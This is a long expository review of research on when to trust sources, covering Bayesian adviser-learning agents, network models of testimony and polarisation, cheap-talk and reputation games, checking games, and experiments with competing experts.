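Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, built software agents that estimate an adviser's quality while doing a task. In one task, an agent chases a moving target around a grid, and an adviser suggests where to go. The adviser's quality ranges from 0, where its suggestions are random, to 10, where they are nearly always the best. The agent assigns a probability to each of five quality levels and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, along with its belief about where the target is.

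Without advice, agents scored −10.7 on average (closer to zero is better). Agents that always followed the adviser scored −3.3 with a good adviser (quality 5), but −13.7 with a poor one (quality 1). Agents that inferred the adviser's quality scored −2.8 with the good adviser and −8.0 with the poor one, and did as well as agents that knew the quality from the start.

The researchers also compared agents that assumed the adviser's quality was constant with agents that allowed a 5% chance of a change at every step. When a good adviser turned bad, the agents that allowed for change recovered much faster. But expecting change lowered their scores when none came. In a version where agents had to ask for advice, the best policy with an adviser that was always random was to stop asking. Agents that assumed constancy asked about once every three games and scored −11.3. Agents that expected change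 asked almost six times a game, in case the adviser had improved, and scored −12.6.

A 5% chance of change per step was also very high for this task. At that rate, an agent's belief about the adviser returned nearly to where it started after about 33 steps, roughly the length of one game, so the agent carried little of what it had learned into the next game. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest using lower rates, or linking changes to events the agent can see, such as a new operator taking over.

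Feedback can also depend on the policy itself. In a second task, where agents lost a point for each question, those that were unsure about the adviser never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer call this rational, given the penalty. But when the adviser was good, agents that assumed so scored 11.5, compared with 10.2 for agents without advice. The unsure agents missed this gain and, because they never asked, couldn't learn that the adviser was good.

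### When the feedback itself may be false

The learning rule assumes that outcomes are true. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that cannot tell which of its feedback is false. The method tracks how the learner's behaviour changes in response to each kind of experience. If one kind keeps pushing the learner back and forth, the method gives it less weight but never discards it, so that trust can recover.

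They tested this on a simulated running robot that learns from rewards. When 30% of the rewards were random, the method raised the average score from 805 to 854, a small gain given how much scores varied between runs, but it raised the worst score from 383 to 634. When the false rewards occurred only in certain situations, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. The method also had a learning-rate problem, since trust became noisy when updated too often and responded slowly to changes in the feedback when updated too rarely.

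Random falsehoods make a learner unstable, but a liar who always tells the same lie may not, because the learner is taught the same thing each time. Repeated reports from a single source posed the same problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may fail against an adversary that adapts to it.

They also argue that early falsehoods can do damage that persists after a model's performance recovers. They trained a network to recognise digits, with every 3 labelled as an 8 and every 5 as a 6 for the first 30% of training. Its accuracy later reached about 98%, but it remained as confident as it had been when those labels were wrong, which they take as a sign of damage. This is weak evidence, since a network that is right 98% of the time should be confident.

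### Learning which policy to use

If the best policy depends on how fast things change, an agent could try to learn which policy suits its environment. An early version of this problem is whether to judge a trader by one's own experience or by the trader's reputation. Experience is more dependable in the long run, but reputation gives a usable estimate sooner. In *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information*, Fullam and Barber (2007) designed agents that learn from their earnings which of the two to favour, and varied how trustworthy the traders were and how accurate their reputations were.

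Fullam (2007), in *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems*, says that whether an agent should rely on its own experience or on reputations depends on how often it deals with a trader, how fast traders change, and how accurate and expensive reputations are. In Fullam's experiments, a combination that adapted to these conditions was more accurate than either alone.

In *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions in Computational Trust*, Lygizou and Kalles (2024) let customers choose between two trust models, FIRE and CA. In FIRE, customers choose a provider using their own ratings and those of others. In CA, a customer announces a job, and each provider decides from its own past results whether it can do the job well. FIRE copes better with turnover among providers, whereas CA copes better with turnover among customers, because new customers have no ratings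 but the providers keep their experience.

An adaptable customer cannot see these rates of change, so it estimates them from clues such as the share of nearby providers it has not met before. A small neural network learns which model earns more under which conditions. In most of the 18 experiments, adaptable customers did better than those that always used the worse model but not as well as those that always used the better one. Lygizou and Kalles overstate this result when they describe it as finding the optimal policy, but it may still be acceptable to a customer that does not know which model is better.

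The adaptable customers beat both groups in a few experiments, including one where up to 2% of providers and 5% of customers changed every round. Lygizou and Kalles suggest this happened because conditions differed from place to place, so no single model was best for everyone. A newcomer with no ratings could use CA while an established customer nearby used FIRE.

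## Who talks to whom

Most of the agents discussed so far listen to sources but are not sources themselves. In a community, people use each other's beliefs as evidence, so one person's trust policy also affects the quality of the reports that others hear. How well a policy works therefore depends on the network of who talks to whom. Mayo-Wilson studied this with a model of scientists who each know one subject first-hand and must ask colleagues about the rest.

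### A community of specialists

The scientists in the model are medical researchers who want to know which of several pills work. Each treats patients with only one of the pills. Researchers who are in contact, called neighbours, share their patients' results if they study the same pill. If they study different pills, they tell each other only whether they think a pill works, because outsiders often can't assess the data behind an opinion. A researcher's data may mislead her about her own pill for a while, but with her statistical method she eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it.

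For every other pill she follows one of six rules. Three of them tell her to believe a single person:

- a neighbour picked at random
- a neighbour who studies the pill, or a random neighbour if none of them does
- the neighbour with the shortest chain of contacts to someone who studies the pill

The other three are majority versions, in which she polls all the neighbours who qualify instead of picking one. Mayo-Wilson calls people who believe a random neighbour "Reidians", after Thomas Reid, but says that no philosopher recommends rules this simple. The rules are useful because they isolate two disagreements among philosophers, over whether a hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker and whether she should side with the majority.

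Mayo-Wilson judges the rules by whether they eventually lead everyone to the truth, how quickly they do so, and how many false beliefs remain if some error is unavoidable.

If nobody ever mishears anyone and some chain of contacts connects every pair of researchers, four of the six rules always lead the whole community to the truth, even the rule of believing a random neighbour. In any round there is some chance that a specialist's neighbour asks the specialist, that someone else then asks that neighbour, and so on until everyone has the right answer. This chance may be small, but it keeps recurring, so the right answer eventually reaches everyone. After that, nobody can hear anything else. A longer version of Mayo-Wilson's paper compares the community to a lost tourist who picks a street at random at every corner and, given unlimited time, will find the hotel.

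The exceptions are the majority versions of the first two rules. Imagine three blue-pill researchers who talk mainly to each other, know nobody who studies the orange pill, and start out thinking that the orange pill doesn't work. In every round, each polls her neighbours, finds that most of them agree with her, and keeps her opinion, however much evidence the orange-pill researchers collect. The three are in an echo chamber, even though none of them has to be biased or dishonest. A researcher who picks neighbours at random escapes because she sometimes picks an outsider. Polling only the neighbours nearest to a specialist also works, because the right answer can then spread outwards from the specialist one step at a time.

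The four successful rules are also about equally fast when questions are hard. Mayo-Wilson simulated about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 researchers, with five pills to study. The table gives averages for networks of 50. Its last two columns show how often researchers end up wrong about pills they don't study when neighbours misunderstand each other 1% and 40% of the time, respectively.

| Whom the researcher believes | Rounds until all are right, easy questions | Rounds until all are right, hard questions | Wrong, 1% garbled | Wrong, 40% garbled |
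|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random neighbour | 109 | 11,717 | 16.7% | 49.1% |
| A specialist neighbour, if any | 69 | 11,668 | 8.3% | 46.7% |
| The neighbour nearest to a specialist | 51 | 11,670 | 2.3% | 46.1% |
| A majority of the nearest neighbours | 51 | 12,062 | 1.7% | 42.5% |

The small differences on hard questions could be due to chance. Specialists need thousands of rounds to discover whether a pill works, and all of the rules spread the news quickly by comparison. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of flight, which took people millennia to work out but only a few years to spread around the world.

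### When messages get garbled

The rules differ much more once researchers misspeak, mishear or lie at some fixed rate. No rule that relies on a limited memory can then guarantee that everyone stays right, because a researcher will occasionally mishear all her neighbours for the whole period her memory covers. But repeating a question makes errors rare. At an error rate of 1%, someone who asks a neighbour the same question five times and takes the most common answer will get that neighbour's opinion wrong about once in 100,000 times.

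The researchers in the simulations remember only the latest round, and their errors settle at a steady rate. Those who believe random neighbours are wrong 16.7% of the time even though only one message in a hundred is garbled, because an opinion may pass through many people before it reaches them. If each person garbles a yes-or-no message with probability *ε*, the chance that it is wrong after *n* steps is

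[1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^*n*] / 2

When *ε* is 0.01, the answer is wrong 1% of the time after one step, 9% after ten and 17% after twenty. Asking someone near a specialist keeps the chain short, and polling several such people cancels out some of the errors. When 40% of messages are garbled, no rule does well, because even a specialist's neighbour hears the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Requiring some reason to trust a speaker therefore helps in this environment, although it made almost no difference when communication was perfect and questions were hard. However, the simulations assume that researchers can always tell who is a specialist. Mayo-Wilson proves that, with perfect communication, the four rules still lead to the truth even if researchers recognise the right person only one time in a million. This doesn't show that error rates would stay low with garbled messages, so the advantage shown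 in the lower rows of the table is probably an upper limit.

Mayo-Wilson also varied how *insular* the community was, meaning the average share of a researcher's neighbours who study the same pill. Insular communities usually reach their final state sooner, because specialists who pool their data make discoveries faster. But they end up with more false beliefs, because news from another specialty has to pass through more people. As insularity increases, errors rise quickly under the first two rules in the table and slowly under the last two. A credulous policy may therefore be good enough in a well-mixed department but poor in an insular one. Mayo-Wilson suggests that the best compromise is a "small world" network, in which close-knit groups have enough outside contacts that news between them passes through few people.

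### Polarisation among agents who want the truth

Mayo-Wilson's specialists ignore other people's opinions about their own pill, so there is always someone whose belief rests on evidence alone. In the model of Hahn and colleagues, all the agents investigate the same claim, and each combines a little evidence of his own with what his neighbours say, so nobody's belief rests on evidence alone. The community is *polarised* if some members become firmly convinced of the claim and others of its opposite.

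The simulations used networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents and ran for 50 rounds. In each round, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world. If it was more than 80% sure of its view, it might also state that view to its neighbours. In some runs the agents revised their trust in sources by Olsson's rule, which compares reports with current beliefs, and in others they treated every source as 66% reliable. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence but no reports from other agents.

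Shadows sometimes polarised when they updated their trust, but never when their trust was fixed. Agents who talked to each other polarised more often, even with fixed trust. Talking and updating trust strengthened each other's effect on polarisation, especially in large networks. Talking also made beliefs more accurate when the evidence from the world was good and less accurate when it was poor. Network size had no consistent effect on accuracy.

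No community of fixed-trust shadows counted as polarised, partly because the measure required one belief above 0.999 and another below 0.001. An agent who treats sources as 66% reliable needs eleven more reports on one side than on the other to reach either extreme, and a shadow received only about five reports in all. But Hahn and colleagues found the same general pattern when they measured the widest gap between agents' beliefs, so the effect of talking is not just an artefact of the measure.

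Talking can divide agents even when they all trust each other equally. Three reports in a row that agree are enough to make a fixed-trust agent speak. If the evidence is right 55% of the time, an agent's first three pieces will all be wrong 9% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it is right 75% of the time. Once he speaks, he may repeat himself in later rounds, and his neighbours count each repetition as new evidence. When they start to agree with him, he takes this as confirmation, although they may only be repeating his own opinion. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are naive in treating all reports as independent. This mistake may cause much of the polarisation.

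Agents with fixed trust can maintain a minority view only if they have like-minded neighbours. They polarised somewhat less when connections were more random. Agents that update their trust don't need like-minded neighbours, because they can come to distrust anyone who disagrees with them.

The harm from distrust takes time to appear. Von Sydow and colleagues ran similar simulations with 50 agents and a true claim. When evidence was right 66% of the time, the average belief after about 20 rounds was closest to the truth among agents who talked and updated their trust, followed by those who talked but kept their trust fixed, then by the two kinds of isolated agent. Later, the talkers with fixed trust overtook the updaters, some of whose communities had split into stable camps. Isolated agents with fixed trust should eventually overtake both groups, because they settle on the truth in the end.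 When evidence was right 90% of the time, nearly everyone who talked reached the truth, and the updaters reached it sooner.

The researchers disagreed about how to interpret this. Speed is valuable to someone deciding whether there is a tiger in the forest, but a community with years to decide whether a vaccine is safe has more to lose from a permanent split.

These models also affect what people can infer from real disputes. In an experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it did not. Both groups judged the study they agreed with more convincing, and each became surer of its original view. Psychologists often take such behaviour as a sign that people are defending what they want to believe. Hahn and colleagues point out that their updaters, which can come to treat a source's reports as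 evidence for the opposite, may behave the same way even though accuracy is their only goal. Polarisation is therefore weak evidence of bad motives, though people in any particular dispute may still have them.

### Trusting people who share one's beliefs

Hahn and colleagues' agents exchange opinions. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, describe how mistrust can divide even people who show each other their evidence.

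In one model, doctors choose between two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the doctors don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Each doctor uses the treatment she currently prefers, and everyone sees everyone's results. If they all accept these results, they always end up agreeing. Sometimes they agree on A, the worse treatment, because once everyone prefers A, nobody tests B any more.

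Weatherall and O'Connor then made each doctor less sure of a colleague's evidence the further apart their beliefs were. To do this they used a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence:

new belief = P(H given E) × *q* + P(H given not-E) × (1 − *q*)

Here H is the claim that B is better, E is the result the colleague reports, and *q* is how sure the doctor is, after hearing the report, that the result is real. Suppose the doctor initially gives H a probability of 0.30, and the result is 60% likely if B is better and 40% likely if it is worse. If she is certain that the result is real, her belief in H rises to 0.39. If she is 70% sure, it rises only to 0.34. If she is 46% sure, which is how likely she thought the result was before the report, it stays at 0.30.

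This kind of mistrust can split the community permanently. Doctors who prefer A collect no evidence about B themselves, and they disregard the results of colleagues who do.

Weatherall and O'Connor mainly ask why people who disagree about one subject so often disagree about others. Americans who reject climate science, for instance, also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk. In the model, doctors try to settle several unrelated questions and trust colleagues according to how much they agree across all of them. The doctors form factions whose members share a whole set of beliefs. This happens because a doctor who agrees with a colleague about one treatment accepts more of that colleague's evidence about another, not because an ideology connects the beliefs. On the whole, mistrust of colleagues who disagree also makes the community's beliefs less accurate.

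Like belief-based updating, this policy is tempting when people have no better evidence of reliability, but they may follow it even when they do. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment in which participants were less willing to trust people with good track records on a task if they thought those people had different political beliefs.

A community that knows it contains misinformation has a different reason to discount reports. Suppose a fifth of the reports in the example above are invented by someone who always says that B did badly. Only 48% of all reports will then favour B, so a doctor who takes them at face value will eventually conclude that B is worse. A doctor who knows how common the inventions are will reach the truth, but will need about one and a half times as many reports as if they were all genuine. This caution slows learning, but it does less harm than mistrust that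 depends on who agrees with whom, because everyone discounts the same reports by the same amount and so the doctors have no reason to divide into camps.

### Honest agents who share everything

Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, removed mistrust and double counting. Their agents pass on evidence instead of opinions, never lie, know how accurate each piece is, and never count the same piece twice. In the main simulations, each of 100 agents starts with one piece of evidence, which is right 59% of the time on average, so about 41 of them start out leaning the wrong way. If the agents pooled all their evidence, they would usually find the truth.

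The agents meet in pairs. Stein and colleagues varied *homophily*, the tendency to meet people with similar beliefs, and capacity, the number of pieces of information an agent could pass on at a meeting. At the strongest homophily setting, an agent was about a thousand times as likely to hear from someone who shared his belief exactly as from someone whose degree of belief differed by 0.50. The sender chose the most accurate pieces for and against a claim, in proportion to her own belief, so someone 80% sure of the claim sent about four pieces in favour for every one against.

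High capacity brought all agents to the truth when they mixed freely, but when they met mostly like-minded agents, it split them into opposed camps and gave the least accurate beliefs of all. Low capacity gave middling results in both cases. With high capacity, agents who start out wrong quickly collect a lot of misleading evidence from each other. Their beliefs become more extreme, which makes them less likely to meet anyone who could correct them and more likely to send one-sided evidence. Agents with low capacity change their minds more slowly, so they have time to meet agents from the other side.

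Stein and colleagues conclude that designers of social media should consider limiting the flow of information, but their results seem to support limits only in a narrower range of conditions. On average across all settings, higher capacity made the population more accurate. By a rough estimate from their regression, it reduced accuracy only where homophily was at least about 1.4 standard deviations above its average. For agents who began on the wrong side, the threshold was about one standard deviation. Even in the worst conditions, sharing left the population better off on average than at the start.

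The agents are also less ideal than the title implies. They weigh each piece of evidence correctly but ignore how it reached them. An agent who knew he mostly heard from like-minded people would expect one-sided evidence whether he was right or wrong, so he would give it less weight.

In the University of Groningen's *How a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas* (2026), the researchers warn that the effects could be even more severe among real people, who are less honest and reason less well. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the model. Real people read only a fraction of what others send them and move only part of the way towards other people's views, which may protect them as low capacity does. It is also unclear how strong homophily is outside the model. Research reviewed by Hahn and colleagues found echo chambers among political blogs and on Twitter, but other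 studies found that social media users often come across opposing views.

Contact with the other side may not be enough either. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment that paid Americans to spend a month following a Twitter bot that showed them messages from their political opponents. Republicans became substantially more conservative, and Democrats showed no clear change. In Stein and colleagues' main model, such contact can only help, because agents accept evidence from anyone they meet.

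### Which results survive a change of model

Researchers disagree about whether more communication makes a community more accurate. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad attributes this partly to their models treating different things as communication. Assaad put three kinds into one simulation, in which ten agents investigated a true claim for 100 rounds and each received one piece of evidence per round. Agents then shared the evidence itself, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours' beliefs, or said only whether they thought the claim was true. A fourth group did not communicate.

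When agents interpreted evidence correctly, sharing it worked best, averaging came second, and both were better than silence. When Assaad made some agents overrate favourable evidence and others underrate it, averaging worked best because their errors partly cancelled out. If the evidence was also weak, sharing it was worse than silence, since agents who misread evidence went wrong faster when they had more of it.

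Agents who told each other only yes or no generally did worse than agents who said nothing, and the whole group often agreed on a falsehood. An agent with eight neighbours heard eight opinions for every piece of evidence he collected, and gave each opinion as much weight as a piece of evidence. If the first few results were misleading, the opinions based on them soon outweighed everything the agents found later. Assaad concludes that scientists should disclose their evidence or their degree of belief.

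Yet opinions alone were enough in Mayo-Wilson's model, because a specialist there never changes her mind about her own pill in response to what others say, so her opinion always reflects her evidence. Opinions shared without evidence become unreliable when everyone's opinion depends on everyone else's and hearers don't allow for this.

The effect of talking mostly to similar people also depends on the model. Researchers in Mayo-Wilson's model learn faster in insular communities because their contacts have relevant data. In Stein and colleagues' model, agents who keep to similar agents do worse because their contacts share their errors. Chemists who mostly talk to other chemists are like Mayo-Wilson's researchers, while a group that forms because its members already agree is like Stein and colleagues' agents.

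The least dependable result is that less communication helps. Assaad recounts that in Zollman's best-known simulation, scientists with fewer contacts were more likely to settle on the better theory, because a well-connected community could abandon it too soon. Other researchers have since questioned this result. In models where agents average their beliefs, more communication usually helps.

The harm from trusting only like-minded people is a much more robust finding. Weatherall and O'Connor report that this policy leads to polarisation in models where agents average their opinions, state their beliefs or share evidence. Stein and colleagues found similar polarisation when agents merely met like-minded people more often. This held when agents could address many people at once, sent only evidence that supported their own side, or tended to reject evidence from another group, but the effect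 was weaker when the initial evidence was more accurate. Better evidence also reduced polarisation in Hahn and colleagues' simulations, but it did not always help those of Assaad's agents who exchanged only yes or no, because their early opinions could still outweigh it.

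## Sources that adapt to whoever trusts them

A salesman may become more honest when his customers start checking his claims, and less honest when they stop. The reliability of such a source depends partly on the hearer's trust policy, so a policy that works today may fail once sources adjust to it.

### How much a biased adviser can communicate

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can tell a decision maker when the two want different things. Their model is the standard one for *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no expense or penalty for the sender, whether true or false.

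Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and advises a mayor how much to spend on repairs. The right amount for the mayor, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. The engineer knows *t* but always wants the mayor to spend *b* more than that, and the mayor knows this. Each loses the square of the difference between what the mayor spends and the amount they each prefer.

If the mayor believed the engineer's figure, the engineer would report *t* + *b*. Once the mayor learned to subtract *b*, the engineer would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. The mayor might then ignore the engineer, who would have no reason to choose his words carefully. Economists call this outcome *babbling*, and it is always possible.

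A vague message can still be credible. Suppose that *b* is 0.10 and the engineer says only "minor damage" or "major damage".

1. The mayor takes "minor" to mean that *t* is below some cut-off *c*, and spends the middle of that range, *c*/2. If he hears "major", he spends (1 + *c*)/2.
2. When *t* is exactly *c*, the engineer must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount he wants, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two amounts.
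3. This gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.30. The mayor spends 0.15 on minor damage and 0.65 on major damage.

If *t* is 0.25, the engineer wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. He tells the truth because exaggerating would get him much more than he wants. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture goes through this derivation and shows that no message can convey anything once the bias reaches 0.25.

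The engineer can use more categories when the bias is smaller, which *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives as a general result. In this example, *N* categories are possible if 2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* is less than 1. The table gives the mayor's average squared error in the most informative case, and his error if he spent whatever the engineer wanted.

| Bias | Usable messages | Mayor's error | Error if he spends what the engineer wants |
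|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.160 |

The last column shows that a mayor who believed every word would do better than one who allowed for the engineer's bias, unless the bias was above about 0.29, because exaggerated figures would harm his decisions less than vague ones. But he would have to be unable to stop believing the engineer. As soon as he began to subtract the bias, the engineer would have a reason to inflate his figures further.

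Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired the proof of the main theorem, which is itself correct.

Cheap talk can be informative only if the source wants different things in different circumstances. The engineer wants to spend little on a sound bridge, so the mayor can learn something from what he says. A job applicant wants the employer to think he is good whether or not he is, so his claim to be good is no evidence. A salesman with two products is in between if he only wants the customer to buy one or the other. Chung and Harbaugh tested such a case in an experiment. Recommendations made customers less likely to buy nothing, and customers partly discounted a recommendation for the product they knew earned the salesman more.

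Sources can say much more if they can prove their claims. Suppose each job applicant can prove that he is at least as good as he is. The best applicants will do so. The next best will then be the strongest of those who haven't offered proof, so they will offer it too, and so on down. An employer who assumes the worst about anyone who offers no proof will therefore learn how good each applicant is. Most real sources fall between these extremes, because they can lie but lose something by doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this case.

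### Earning trust in order to spend it

The engineer and the mayor met only once, but when a source and a hearer meet repeatedly, the source may tell the truth now to be believed later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a hearer who does not know the source's motives. An enemy can gain by behaving like a friend until he would gain more by exploiting the trust he has earned.

A record of true reports is evidence of a source's good motives only to the extent that an enemy would have been likely to lie in those reports. Suppose that 70% of sources are friends who always tell the truth and 30% are enemies. If enemies also tell the truth on small matters, a hundred true reports about such matters leave the probability that a source is a friend at 0.70. If an enemy would have lied one time in ten, twenty true reports raise that probability to 0.95.

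A hearer can sometimes rely even on an enemy. Suppose a source earns 1 from each honest dealing, and after each one there is a 90% chance of another. The source can expect to earn 10 by staying honest, so he will lie only when a lie would earn him more than that. A hearer who knows this can believe him whenever a lie would earn him less. The hearer can also start with small stakes and raise them slowly, which limits the loss if the source turns out to be an enemy. Neither precaution helps if both sides know which dealing will be the last.

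Hedge gives an agent some protection, since its guarantee holds even when sources are dishonest. But the agent must weight each loss by what was at stake, or many honest reports on trivial matters will outweigh a single ruinous lie.

Honest sources also make mistakes, and a hearer who never forgives one will eventually run out of sources. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, models this with a seller whose good products sometimes break. Suppose a working product is worth 1 to the buyer, making it carefully costs the seller 0.50, one carefully made product in ten breaks anyway, and a carelessly made one always breaks. The seller values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. If buyers never react to a breakage, he has no reason to take care. If they stay away for one period, he still earns more by being careless, but if they stay away for two, he earns more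 by taking care. The buyers then know that a breakage was bad luck, but they must still punish him for it, because otherwise he would stop taking care. The two-period punishment costs him about 15% of what he would earn if they could see his effort.

Reputation also fails if a cheat can start again under a new name. To prevent this in Cabral's model, a new name must cost the seller at least 56% of the price of one good product in this example, ignoring accidental breakages. He might pay this by advertising, or by selling cheaply until buyers know him. Distrust of newcomers can therefore be useful even when most of them are honest, because it makes an established name worth keeping, although honest newcomers bear the cost.

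### A checking game

Suppose that a lie gains a source 1 if the hearer believes it and costs the source 4 if someone catches it. If hearers check a share *p* of reports, and a check always exposes a lie, the source can expect to gain

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

A source therefore gains by lying whenever hearers check fewer than one report in five. If nobody checks, every source that cares only about its own gain will lie. So a community of trusting people can create enough liars to make trust unwise, even if it started with none.

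Suppose that a hearer loses 1 by checking a report and 10 by believing a lie. If hearers check a quarter of all reports, sources of this kind lose 0.25 on average by lying, so they tell the truth. Hearers who never check are then as safe as those who do. This supports Sperber's reply to Michaelian, that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant, and shows that a minority of vigilant hearers may be enough to keep speakers honest.

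But once checking has stopped the lies, each checker could save 1 by no longer checking, and if enough of them did, lying would become worthwhile again. When everyone decides for himself, the game settles where hearers check 20% of reports and 10% of reports are lies. Hearers then lose an average of 1 per report whether or not they check, so none of them gains by checking more or less. If the community instead made sure that someone checked 21% of reports, there would be no lies and the average loss would be 0.21. This is a reason to pay for auditors and fact-checkers jointly instead of leaving each hearer to decide whether to check.

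Harsher penalties let hearers check less often, but they don't reduce lying if hearers decide for themselves how often to check. If the penalty for a caught lie is 9 instead of 4, hearers need to check only one report in ten. They will respond by checking half as often as before, and 10% of reports will still be lies. Making checks less burdensome works better. If a check lowers the hearer's payoff by 0.50, hearers will find it worthwhile until only 5% of reports are lies.

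**Public statements need much less checking than private ones.** If a newspaper has 100 readers and any one of them can expose a lie to the rest before they act on it, each reader needs to check only about one report in 450 for a lie to have a 20% chance of being discovered. A swindler who speaks to his victims one at a time avoids this risk.

**People who check reports protect those who don't only if the source can't tell the two groups apart.** A swindler who can recognise people who never check will lie to them and be honest with everyone else. For the same reason, checks should be random. If a hearer checks every fifth report, a swindler who notices the pattern will tell the truth in those reports and lie in the rest.

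### Experiments with competing experts

Besides relying on checking, courts let experts for each side contradict one another, in the hope that the truth will emerge. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested this with 324 students, who answered mathematics problems with two possible answers. They won 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one.

Before each problem, the researchers picked two students as experts and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each student who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for each who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentives. Each expert told the group that the answer was "a" or "b", and could lie. The other students knew that one expert wanted them to get the problem right, but not which one.

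In other versions, experts paid a fine for lying, or the researchers sometimes replaced false statements with true ones before the students heard them. In some of those versions, experts also paid a fine when the researchers replaced their lies. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points.

| Condition | Experts telling the truth, compared with competition alone | Students answering correctly, compared with having no experts |
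|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
| Half of lies corrected, no fine | +5 | +23 |
| Half corrected, with $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| All corrected, with $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 | +44 |

Competition between experts did little on its own. Accuracy rose by 14 points, but the margin of error just includes zero, and students did not earn clearly more money than those without experts. The expert on the students' side typically told the truth, and the other typically lied. Boudreau and McCubbins write in their summary that competition led experts to tell the truth often enough to help, but they had no version with only one expert for comparison.

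Students did much better when both experts told the truth. They seem to have assumed that two experts who agree must be right, which was sensible because both experts lied together only twice. If the friendly expert never lies, any answer the two agree on must be correct. The hostile expert then does best by always contradicting the friendly one, which leaves the students with no information.

Even very small fines worked far better. With a group of eleven, a hostile expert who misled just two students would gain more than a $1 fine took away, so many of these experts seem to have given up profitable lies. They may have expected to fool nobody, or disliked paying a fine for dishonesty. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of the $1 fine on honesty could be anywhere from 15 to 67 points. People who lie for a living, with more at stake, may be harder to deter.

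Correcting half of the experts' lies without fining them barely affected their honesty. The checking game predicts this, because an expert who loses nothing when caught has no reason not to lie.

The exchange of reasons helped students even though the hostile expert always lied. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) analyzed the same experiments again in *Competition in the Courtroom*, dividing students by their scores on a standard mathematics test and problems by their difficulty. With competition alone, the less skilled students earned 7 cents per problem and the more skilled earned 19 cents. With a $15 fine, they earned 35 and 36 cents, so penalties were especially useful to the students least able to judge for themselves.

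Reasons helped students much less on hard problems, where they most needed them. On easy problems, students who read the exchange earned 45 cents, compared with 25 cents under competition alone. On hard problems they earned 12 cents, compared with 13. Like these students, Goldman's novice has to judge arguments he can't follow. Partial correction could do harm. When the researchers corrected half of the lies but fined nobody, students lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems, while those without experts gained 2. The students may have trusted the uncorrected lies because they knew that someone was checking.

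### Bounded distrust

Newspapers and governments rarely pay a fixed fine for a lie, but some lies do them more harm than others. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander based a policy on this, which he called *bounded distrust*. A reader can regard a source as biased and still know which lies it won't tell. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. The liberal should believe the report, because inventing the shooting would cause a huge scandal for the channel.

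Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about rationality and AI, agrees about the stadium in his reply, *On Bounded Distrust* (2022). His reasons are that the claim is specific and physical, people would soon find out if it were false, being wrong would have serious consequences, and the channel has no motive to invent it and no habit of doing so. His confidence would fall to about 95% if there were no footage and the channel had a motive.

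The two disagree about how far the rules still hold. Alexander thinks everyone knows where the lines are, but Mowshowitz thinks that most people don't, that he isn't sure himself, and that the lines have moved. He thinks Alexander's account was largely true in 1995 and plausible in 2015, but that the pandemic showed institutions now face milder consequences for breaking the old rules. He also warns that a source may sacrifice its credibility all at once if enough is at stake, as the enemy does in Sobel's model.

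Even a source that avoids outright lies can mislead. Both writers discuss a *Washington Post* article that linked Abraham Lincoln with Karl Marx. Its evidence included that Lincoln read a newspaper Marx wrote for and that Marx's side had received a reply to a letter. A reader who accepts only the article's literal claims will not conclude that the two men were friends, but Alexander admitted that he might not have noticed the article was misleading if he hadn't also seen a rebuttal.

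Bounded distrust lets people use sources that they would otherwise have to discard. But they have to read slowly and literally, and keep track of what each source can currently get away with. If their knowledge is out of date, they will be most confident about the claims that sources can now safely fake.

### When the checkers may be lying too

A used-car buyer can protect himself by paying for an inspection, but not if the seller owns both the inspection business and the agency that certifies inspectors. Writers on internet forums have discussed what people do, and should do, when deceivers are this capable.

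One response is to ignore sources that might be exploiting trust. A general who suspects that the enemy controls his spies may ignore their reports, and courts keep some kinds of evidence from juries because it might mislead them. This stops liars from influencing decisions, but it also excludes true reports. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence of about 600,000 enemy fighters. His superiors refused to use even a lower figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and the agency accepted the military's count of 299,000.

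Another policy is to remove anyone who might be lying. From 1947, the American government screened its employees for loyalty. There were Soviet spies in the country, but proof was hard to find, and such purges also ruin innocent people. They can make the remaining sources less useful too, because frightened subordinates have a reason to report whatever seems safe.

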